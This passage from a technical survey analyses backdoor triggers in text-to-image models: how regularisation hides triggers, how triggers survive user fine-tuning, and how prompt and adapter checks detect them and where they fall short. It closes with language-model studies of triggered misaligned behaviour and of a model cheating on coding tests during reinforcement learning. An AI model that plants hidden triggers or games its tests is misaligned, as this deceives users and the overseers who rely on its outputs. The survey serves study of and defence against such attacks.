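Images from general prompts changed little, with FIDs of 13.19 to 13.37 for the three versions and 12.37 for the clean model. Replacing the subject also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 3 and 3.5. A single model could protect five faces at once, reducing their similarity scores from 0.75–0.91 to 0.51–0.55.

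Liu and colleagues also removed the retention and prior losses, one at a time. All the figures are DINO similarities. The first two columns show similarity after the user's training, and the last compares pictures generated from class prompts with the clean model's.

| Losses used | Protected subject (lower is better) | Target (higher is better) | Class prompts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
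| Behaviour | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Behaviour and prior | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour and retention | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The retention loss accounts for nearly all of the protection. The prior loss had almost no effect on whether the trigger survived, but it improved results on class prompts, especially when combined with the retention loss. Regularisation while planting this trigger therefore hid it better.

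The absolute values are harder to interpret. The full method scored 0.77 for similarity to the protected subject here, but about 0.30 in the main test. Ruiz and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.774 between real photographs of the same subject, so this score would not normally suggest that the subject had disappeared. The two tests may have used different subjects or measured similarity differently. Comparisons within the table are still informative, although Liu and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied across repeated runs.

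The short user training is a more serious limitation. The clean model produced a good likeness after fifty steps, so an ordinary user might well stop there. But someone who wants to misuse the photographs and keeps getting rabbits has good reason to keep training. The original DreamBooth experiments used about 1,000 steps, and the tests do not show whether PersGuard would still work after that many. Such a person could also download an unprotected model, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

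### When the user's captions are unexpected

PersGuard's main tests assume that the company knows the identifier, class name and caption the user will choose. Liu and colleagues also tested a case in which the user called the subject "xyz puppy" and captioned the photographs "A picture of xyz puppy".

Three versions of PersGuard were trained to prepare for unknown captions. The first used ten different identifiers and general class names such as "animal" and "pet", the second used five caption templates such as "A portrait of …", and the third combined both. In another test, the company had only two-thirds of the photographs and the user trained on the remaining third. The table gives the similarity to the protected subject, where lower values mean better protection. SimAC, included for comparison, adds protective noise to the photographs.

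| Method | Captions known | Captions unknown | Photographs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic PersGuard | 0.242 | 0.782 | 0.880 |
| Several identifiers | 0.374 | 0.753 | 0.827 |
| Several caption templates | 0.380 | 0.570 | 0.590 |
| Both | 0.368 | 0.526 | 0.557 |
| SimAC | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.884 |

A different caption almost completely defeated the basic version of PersGuard. Caption templates helped far more than extra identifiers, perhaps because the text encoder's vectors depend on the whole sentence. With both, PersGuard recovered about half of the protection it had lost, but its protection became weaker when the captions were known, with the score rising from 0.242 to 0.368.

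Liu and colleagues say that the combined version protects better than the noise methods in every setting. In their own results, however, SimAC had the lower similarity score for unknown captions. PersGuard's clear advantage is in the last column. Protective noise cannot help if the user has photographs without it, while PersGuard keeps some of its effect on new photographs of the same subject.

The trigger's effect also depends on the personalisation method. With LoRA, the similarity fell from 0.815 to 0.366, about as much as with full DreamBooth training. With Textual Inversion, it fell only from 0.795 to 0.657. The embedding that Textual Inversion learns doesn't have to resemble the identifier that PersGuard has linked to the rabbit, so a trigger can remain intact in a model without affecting a user who never activates it.

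### The user's own prior preservation

A careful user may turn on DreamBooth's prior preservation loss. If the downloaded model contains a backdoor, the loss uses class images generated by the backdoored model, so it keeps the model near its backdoored behaviour.

Liu and colleagues include this loss when they describe the user's training, but they don't compare results with and without it. The effects below are therefore inferences, and they depend on what the trigger has in common with the user's prompts.

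Suppose the attacker's trigger is "beautiful dog" and its target is a cat. The user trains on "[V] dog" with "a dog" as the class prompt. The class images show ordinary dogs, so they don't teach the trigger directly. But by keeping the model's output for "dog" stable, they also reduce how much training changes its output for other phrases that contain the word, including "beautiful dog".

The linear example from the discussion of prior preservation can be extended to this case. Let each phrase's vector have a similarity of 0.9 with its noun's vector, and let the parts that "[V]" and "beautiful" add be perpendicular to each other and to the nouns:

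$$h_u=0.9\,h_{\text{dog}}+s\,v,\qquad h_t=0.9\,h_{\text{dog}}+s\,w,\qquad s\approx0.44 .$$

Let $h_u$ be the layer's input for the user's prompt, $h_t$ its input for the trigger, and $b$ the change in the layer's output that turns an ordinary dog into the user's dog. Without prior preservation, the smallest weight change that teaches the layer the user's dog is $b\,h_u^{\top}$. This changes the response to the trigger by $(h_u^{\top}h_t)\,b=0.81\,b$, or 81% of the change in the response to the user's prompt. If prior preservation keeps the response to "dog" fixed, the smallest weight change is $\frac1s\,b\,v^{\top}$, where $v$ is the unit vector along the part of $h_u$ orthogonal to the input for "dog", and $s$ is the length of that part. The response to the trigger then doesn't change.

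The result reverses if the attacker and the user chose the same identifier. Suppose the trigger is "[V] car", and "car" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.5. Without prior preservation, the trigger shifts by $0.81\times0.5+s^2\approx0.60$, or about 60%. With prior preservation, "dog" is held fixed, so the user's training can change only "[V]", and the trigger shifts by 100%.

| Attacker's trigger | What it shares with "[V] dog" | Shift without prior preservation | Shift with "dog" fixed |
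|---|---|---|---|
| "beautiful dog" | The noun | 81% | 0% |
| "[V] car" | The identifier | 60% | 100% |

A large shift doesn't necessarily remove the target, because the new change adds to the trigger's existing effect. The example is also limited to a single layer with one vector per prompt, but it suggests that a user's prior preservation can protect a trigger that shares the class noun and disrupt one that shares the identifier.

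The class prompt can also contain the trigger. If "beautiful car" produces a dog and the user chooses "a photo of a beautiful car" as the class prompt, most of the class images will show the dog. The loss then trains the model on pictures of the dog captioned "beautiful car", the same kind of mismatched pair that planted the backdoor. With 1,000 class images and an attack success rate of 80%, about 800 would show the dog, so anyone who looked through the images would notice.

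Leakage causes a milder version of this problem. If the backdoor has already damaged the plain prompt "car", a user who trains on pictures of their own car will get damaged class images, and the loss will help preserve the damage.

Generating the class images with a trusted copy of the original model would avoid both problems. If the class prompt contained the trigger, training on these images would even help remove it, much as training on normal pictures with the trigger in their captions did for Zhai and colleagues. The generated images should cause less trouble than the outside photographs that Ulusan and Kiefer tried, because their style would be nearly the same as that of the model being trained.

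The closest test comes from language models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with a backdoor in classifying film reviews by sentiment. Further training on mathematics and programming reduced the ASR to 67% and accuracy on the reviews to 81%. When the training also included clean film reviews, accuracy rose to 87.79% and the ASR returned to 100%, even though the clean reviews did not teach the trigger.

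This supports the idea that training on old, trigger-free examples can protect a backdoor as a side effect. But it is only an analogy for image models, and the added reviews were existing data, not the backdoored model's own output.

### Protection on the user's side

Some personalisation methods restrict the user's training to make it safer, but they may address a danger other than backdoor triggers. For example, *When and Where Do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (ICCV 2025) proposes Safe-Zone Training, which counters protective noise in the photographs.

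The method compresses the photographs as JPEG files, which weakens fine pixel patterns. It trains the new embedding only at the noisier time steps, because the added patterns do most of their damage when a picture contains little noise. It also ignores errors outside the subject, so that the embedding doesn't learn from the background.

Safe-Zone Training doesn't remove a trigger that is already in the downloaded model. It only cleans up the photographs and limits how the embedding learns from them. It also wouldn't correct a false caption. A clear photograph of a dog labelled "car" still shows a dog after JPEG compression, and the noisier steps used for training determine the image's overall layout.

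### Checking prompts while the model runs

A website that hosts image models can check each prompt for signs of a trigger. The simplest method is to check only the text. Zhai and colleagues tested a text filter called ONION on BadT2I's corner-picture trigger. ONION uses a language model to find and delete words that seem out of place.

| Filter setting | ASR | FID on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|
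| Off | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Lenient | 82.2% | 14.56 |
| Medium | 65.7% | 17.69 |
| Strict | 17.8% | 18.86 |

The strict filter stopped most attacks but also deleted useful words from normal prompts, which made the pictures worse. A website could block this trigger more easily by removing all invisible characters. Neither approach is likely to catch "beautiful car", because the phrase looks ordinary.

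Other methods examine how the model processes the prompt. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the image. These maps normally differ from word to word, but they become more alike when a trigger affects the whole image, so T2IShield flags prompts with unusually similar maps. It reached an F1 score of 88.9% on two kinds of attack. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts that the method catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

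This sign should be strongest when the trigger replaces the entire prompt, and other triggers leave different patterns. In Zhai and colleagues' attention maps, attention to the trigger for the corner picture fell on the corner. For the trigger that turned a dog into a cat, it fell on the nose, whiskers and ears, and only for the style trigger did it spread across the whole image. Liu and colleagues found that attention to "sks" fell on the dog's head both in a normally personalised model and in one where PersGuard turned the dog into a rabbit. A trigger planted through personalisation could therefore be hard to distinguish from an ordinary identifier using a method based on attention.

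*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) instead checks how consistent the model's noise estimates are across time steps. Estimates at neighbouring steps normally agree fairly well, but a trigger can disturb this agreement during part of the process. *STEDiff* (Pan and colleagues, 2026) also uses changes across time steps, together with patterns in the weights, and reports a detection rate of up to 99.8%. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) checks the activity of individual neurons and covers newer transformer-based models as well as the UNet.

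The 88.9% and the 99.8% are not comparable, because the first is an F1 score and the second is the best reported detection rate. A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which can outnumber correct warnings when backdoors are rare. If a platform checked 10,000 adapters, ten of which had a backdoor, a test that catches 99% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters would produce about 110 warnings, and only about ten would be correct. Some newer attacks also lower detection rates, as *Awakening the Hydra* reports for its own attack against several existing defences.

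### Checking an adapter before anyone uses it

Prompt checks can detect a trigger only when someone uses it. A platform examining an adapter at upload doesn't know which phrase to try. Lyu and colleagues argue that generating pictures for every possible phrase would take too much computation, and they propose a check based on word similarities that needs less.

The platform takes the adapter's advertised subject, such as "car", and lists common phrases that contain it, like "cool car", "old car" and "red car". It measures how similar each phrase is to plain "car" in the base model, then loads the adapter and measures again. A harmless adapter should change the similarities only slightly. MasqLoRA moves "cool car" away from "car" and towards "cat", so the similarity for that phrase should drop sharply while the others stay about the same.

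Lyu and colleagues found such a drop in similarity in both the text encoder and the denoiser when they tested a MasqLoRA adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With a benign adapter, the similarities stayed close to those of the base model. The researchers present this as a direction for future auditing and don't give a detection rate, a threshold or a count of false alarms over a larger collection of adapters.

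The check suits MasqLoRA particularly well because the attack's contrastive loss creates the change that the check measures. It would work less well on the many DreamBooth backdoors and some adapters that change only the denoiser, because the similarity between the text encoder's vectors for "cool car" and "car" would not change. The platform would have to compare the denoiser's responses instead, which takes more computation and requires more choices about what to measure.

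The list of phrases is another weak point. Lyu and colleagues expect attackers to prefer common words, so a list of frequent adjectives is a sensible start. But an attacker who wants a private trigger could choose a rare string or a combination of two ordinary words, and a list of single adjectives would miss both. A harmless adapter may also be trained to give a phrase a new meaning. If it is trained to produce one particular car under the name "midnight car", the similarity between that phrase and "car" may also drop.

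A sharp drop therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove there is a backdoor. The platform can generate a few pictures from the suspicious phrase with and without the adapter. If "a photo of a cool car" produces a car without the adapter and a cat with it, the platform has found the trigger. Knowing the phrase also makes repair easier, since training on normal pictures with the trigger in their captions quickly removed BadT2I's backdoor.

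## Whether an attacker would use regularisation

Some of the results so far could be read as showing that regularisation, including prior preservation, suppresses triggers and therefore protects people who use personalised models. Lyu and colleagues' ordinary poisoned adapter, trained mostly on clean pictures, produced its target only 5.4% of the time, and fixed EWC kept Lu and colleagues' trigger at 0% on both style adapters.

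The objection is that the person who plants a trigger usually also chooses the loss. Truong and colleagues describe backdoor attackers as changing both the training data and the training objective. Such an attacker can leave out any term that weakens the trigger and keep any term that hides it. The objection applies only when the attacker controls the training.

### Who chooses the loss

Someone who publishes a finished model or adapter controls every term of the training loss, so regularisation can't constrain them. A claim on the download page that the model was trained with prior preservation would be no reassurance, because users can't easily check it and it wouldn't rule out a backdoor even if it were true. Struppek and colleagues' trigger worked reliably at settings where output matching kept the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts almost unchanged.

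An attacker who can only tamper with a user's training pictures can't stop the user from turning on prior preservation. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that people who add protective noise to pictures have no control over the training that follows.

Even then, the user's regularisation limits the damage without removing its source. Suppose an attacker swaps one of a user's six car photographs for a picture of a dog, and the user captions all six "[V] car". With "car" as the class prompt, prior preservation helps keep the dog out of ordinary car pictures. It doesn't correct the false caption, so "[V] car" could still sometimes produce a dog. The five genuine photographs protect better against that. In Huang and colleagues' mixtures, the target appeared at most 2% of the time when only one or two of the six pictures showed it.

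A website that trains adapters for its users, as Civitai does, falls between these cases. The user supplies the pictures and captions, but the site could require a regularisation term, which might stop some careless or opportunistic attacks. But a determined attacker could still train the adapter on a home computer and upload the finished file.

Owners and protectors also control the loss, but they don't want to lose customers. Liu and colleagues expect individuals or government agencies to ask a company to protect particular faces, but most of the model's users have no connection to those faces. PersGuard therefore includes a loss term that preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary class prompts.

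A company that wants to prove it owns a model has similar reasons to regularise. Huang and colleagues suggest linking "[X] car" to cars that carry company X's logo, because an image of an unrelated dog would be weak evidence of who made the model. The company needs this trigger to stay private and the model to work normally for everyone else.

### Why a publisher might regularise

A backdoored adapter has to attract users before it can affect them. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a popular paid adapter and offers the copy for free. People choose adapters largely by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings. The uploader can select flattering previews, but good ratings depend on how the adapter performs for other people.

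Chen and colleagues' attack for this situation, which they call concept hijacking, adds a brand's logo when a prompt contains a common word such as "sportswear". Leaving aside the procedure that makes the trigger robust to weight changes, its loss is

$$L=L_{\text{distill}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{hijack}}+\lambda L_{\text{pre}} .$$

$L_{\text{hijack}}$ is the noise-prediction loss on pictures with the logo. $L_{\text{distill}}$ is an output-matching loss that trains the copy to reproduce the frozen original adapter's noise estimates on clean pictures. $L_{\text{pre}}$ is the ordinary noise-prediction loss on the same clean pictures. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda$ balance the three losses.

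Two of the three terms are therefore regularisation. $L_{\text{pre}}$ closely resembles DreamBooth's prior preservation loss, because the original adapter generated the clean pictures, but it preserves the adapter's advertised style rather than a general class such as "car".

A publisher has a strong reason to regularise, because it keeps the model's ordinary output good. When Struppek and colleagues trained their encoder without the utility loss term, it no longer handled ordinary prompts. Few people would keep using such a model, so a reliable trigger in it would have little effect.

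Another reason for an attacker to use regularisation is to prevent accidental activation. In the semantic-level attack, a moderate regularisation weight cut the share of incomplete triggers that produced the target from about 80% to between 3% and 6%. This matters most to an attacker with a private trigger, since anyone who sees the target by accident may investigate.

Chen and colleagues also built an attack called task injection, which uses a secret key. It changes the keys and values in cross-attention directly and needs no pictures. A preservation term keeps the adapter's response to ordinary prompts close to the original adapter's. They chose this method partly because they expected that fine-tuning the model to link a meaningless secret key to unrelated content would destabilise it and cause accidental activations.

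Across 20 combinations of target and adapter, covering both kinds of attack, the accidental rate was at most 4% for prompts without any trigger word and at most 6% for prompts with the adapter's normal activation word. These rates subtract how often the harmless adapter produced similar content. They are all multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 images per test. A result of 0% from 50 images is still compatible with a true rate of several per cent.

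### Why a publisher might not bother

An attacker who uses Textual Inversion has nothing to gain from an extra term, because prompts without the new token stay the same anyway.

With other methods, the main risk of regularising is that it weakens the trigger, particularly one made of ordinary words. Lyu and colleagues' baseline with "cool car" is a severe example. But MasqLoRA reached 99.8% with the same share of clean pictures, and the semantic-level attack lost reliability only at higher regularisation weights. How much regularisation weakens the trigger therefore depends heavily on the method and settings, and an attacker who can test and retrain before publishing can often avoid most of the loss.

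The extra computation is a small obstacle. If making class images doubles or triples the training time, as Zeng and colleagues estimate, a five-minute DreamBooth run takes 10 to 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues' concept hijacking needs fewer than 20 clean pictures. Finding good settings takes longer, because each attempt means training again and testing on several kinds of prompt. Someone planting a trigger as a prank may not bother.

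An attacker who adds a poorly chosen regularisation term may also gain nothing from the extra work. In Lu and colleagues' tests without a style adapter, output matching and fixed EWC with squared error preserved behaviour on clean prompts no better than training on the backdoor loss alone. EWC helped only with a cosine matching loss.

Finally, some attackers want as many people as possible to see the target, so accidental activation can be useful to them. Suppose that out of every 1,000 prompts, 10 contain the full trigger and 50 contain an incomplete version. These counts are invented, but the activation rates below are those of the semantic-level attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

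| | No regularisation | Regularisation weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target appears for a full trigger | 10 | 10 |
| Target appears for an incomplete trigger | 39 | 1.5 |
| Total per 1,000 prompts | 49 | 11.5 |

Regularising removes about three quarters of the target's appearances. It also delays discovery, but the delay may not increase the total audience. Suppose users report one appearance in 100 and the platform removes the model after the first report. The target then appears 100 times on average before removal, whether or not the attacker regularised. Regularisation raises the number of prompts this takes from about 2,000 to about 8,700.

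The calculation assumes that full and incomplete triggers are equally likely to lead to a report. That is plausible when the trigger is an ordinary phrase, since users don't expect the target in either case. Some targets may attract few reports. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could dismiss an unexpected logo as a random flaw in the picture.

An attacker seeking a large audience would still want the model to produce good ordinary pictures, because blurred or deformed ones drive users away without showing them the target. This attacker has reason to train on clean pictures of the advertised subject, but little reason to train on prompts that nearly match the trigger, such as "beautiful house". An attacker with a private trigger has reason to do both.

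### What published attacks used

The table lists the term or data that each attack used to preserve ordinary output, and the purpose it served. It includes PersGuard, which uses the same techniques for protection.

| Attack | Protection for ordinary output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Textual Inversion | No added term; the old embeddings and denoiser stay frozen | Prompts without the new token cannot change |
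| Huang and colleagues, DreamBooth | Probably none | Not stated |
| Struppek and colleagues | Output matching in the text encoder | Keep ordinary prompts working |
| BadT2I | Output matching in the denoiser | Keep ordinary prompts working and stop parts of a phrase from acting as triggers |
| EvilEdit | Output matching, according to Lu and colleagues | Keep ordinary prompts working |
| Naseh and colleagues | Clean pictures for each half of a two-word trigger | Stop one word from producing the target |
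| Semantic-level attack | Matching keys and values on incomplete triggers | Stop partial descriptions from producing the target |
| *Tuning Just Enough* | Output matching in the text encoders | Preserve the embeddings of clean prompts |
| MasqLoRA, by Lyu and colleagues | Clean pictures in 70% of the training pairs | Keep the adapter's advertised function |
| Chen and colleagues, common-word trigger | Matching the original adapter's outputs, plus clean pictures | Imitate a popular adapter |
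| Chen and colleagues, secret trigger | Matching the original adapter's keys and values | Keep the advertised function and avoid accidental activation |
| Lu and colleagues | Output matching plus EWC | Preserve clean prompts and the adapter's style |
| PersGuard, by Liu and colleagues | Prior preservation loss, applied as output matching on class prompts | Keep the model normal for other users |

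Researchers who design these attacks normally use regularisation. Eleven of the 13 entries add a term or clean data to protect ordinary output. Output matching is the most common form. Liu and colleagues adopted PersGuard's term from DreamBooth's prior preservation loss, but their version matches the clean model's predictions.

The table is weaker evidence of what real attackers would do. Researchers score attacks on stealth as well as success, using measures such as FID and the CLIP score on clean prompts. An attack that ruined ordinary pictures would compare badly with earlier work and be harder to publish. Someone who wants to embarrass a company or play a joke may care much less about these scores.

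The choice may also depend on whose code an attacker uses. Someone who reuses an attack from the table would usually get its regularisation without deliberately choosing it. If an attacker instead puts mismatched pictures into a standard DreamBooth script, they might get none, since the version of Hugging Face's script discussed earlier leaves prior preservation off by default.

### Evidence from real platforms

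Chen and colleagues' tests on Civitai and Liblib, another site for sharing image models, come closest to a real incident. The researchers uploaded poisoned adapters whose target was either a brand logo or a printed web link, and the adapters passed both sites' checks. The triggers also worked in the sites' own image generators, with success rates near 100% in tests of 100 images per setting.

In this controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the poisoned adapters private, deleted them afterwards and informed the platforms. A private adapter can't attract complaints from other users and may receive less scrutiny than a public one. The researchers do not claim that their adapters would survive later scans, retrospective moderation or user reports.

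Chen and colleagues also report a small pilot in which harmless-looking variants of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. They say the poisoned adapters were private, so the downloaded variants were presumably clean. The pilot suggests that an unknown uploader can quickly find users by imitating a popular adapter, but they present it as a case study, not as evidence of how fast such files generally spread.

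These tests show that an attack was feasible on two platforms, but not whether anyone has released a backdoored image model or adapter to cause harm, or whether such a person would regularise it. A lack of reported cases would not settle the question. According to Chen and colleagues, the two sites' similarity checks are meant to catch reposted files, and current platforms examine images but not adapter weights. Users are also least likely to notice a backdoor that is well regularised and has a private trigger.

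### A comparison with language models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested regularisation's effect on a trigger more directly, in language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations that contained risky financial advice. Each conversation began with a trigger in the system message, the instruction that precedes a user's question. They trained a separate model for each of four triggers: a random code, a date, an unusual persona and a string of digits.

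The training loss had two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid s_{\text{ref}},x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\text{ref}},x)\big)\right].$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ trains the model to give the risky answers after the trigger. The second term is a form of output matching, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the response distribution of the model in training, $f_\theta$, has moved from that of the frozen original model, $f_0$. In this term, $x$ is a user's question, and the reference context $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the default one, with no added system message.

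Zhao and colleagues then asked the models general questions outside finance and measured how often the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to the model's intended behaviour. They tested each model with its own trigger and with five other contexts, including the default. The table gives the misalignment rates.

| Trigger | With trigger, no regularisation | With trigger, regularised | Other contexts, no regularisation | Other contexts, regularised |
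|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 61.3% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| Date | 60.8% | 59.5% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| Persona | 67.0% | 61.1% | 27.7% | 2.4% |
| String of digits | 57.1% | 68.8% | 48.8% | 3.3% |

Without regularisation, the bad behaviour was only weakly tied to its trigger. For the string of digits, the rate of bad behaviour was 57.1% with the trigger and 48.8% without it. Regularisation reduced the rate in other contexts to below 5% for all four triggers. The average rate with the trigger barely changed, from 61.4% to 62.7%, although the persona trigger became weaker. Without a figure for the spread between repeated training runs, the individual changes are hard to interpret.

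Zhao and colleagues also tested a method they call replay, which is closer to DreamBooth's prior preservation loss. The original model generates responses in the default context, and the new model trains on them alongside the task data. In one test, they taught the same Llama model to mention goblins under a particular system message. Replay reduced goblin mentions under other messages from 50.5% to 5.4%, while the rate under the training message rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.7%. The KL term had almost the same effect. Training on a model's own earlier output can therefore confine a new behaviour without weakening it.

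The protection also spread beyond the context that the researchers regularised. They suggest this is because a language model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in many contexts, so preserving the persona protects all of them. Image models may not have an equivalent. In Kim and colleagues' small experiment with points in a plane, prior preservation protected the chosen cluster but not the others. Likewise, keeping an image model's "car" stable might do little to protect "clock".

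The triggers also differ, because a random code in a separate system message is easy to distinguish from an ordinary conversation, whereas "beautiful car" and "car" are closely related prompts. In experiments on 120 fine-tuned models, Zhao and colleagues found that a behaviour spread less when the training context was further from the default in the model's internal representations. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for another. If image models follow the same pattern, ordinary phrases would be the triggers that most need regularisation and are hardest to confine.

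In another experiment from the same study, regularisation almost eliminated a behaviour. When Qwen3-4B learned coding by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, it cheated on the tests in 49.8% of its answers. A similar penalty cut this to 0.2%, even under the system message used in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had to discover cheating by trial and error, and the penalty made it less likely to try it, whereas fine-tuning on examples teaches a behaviour directly. Training an image model on dogs captioned "beautiful car" also teaches by example, so the financial-advice experiment is the closer comparison.
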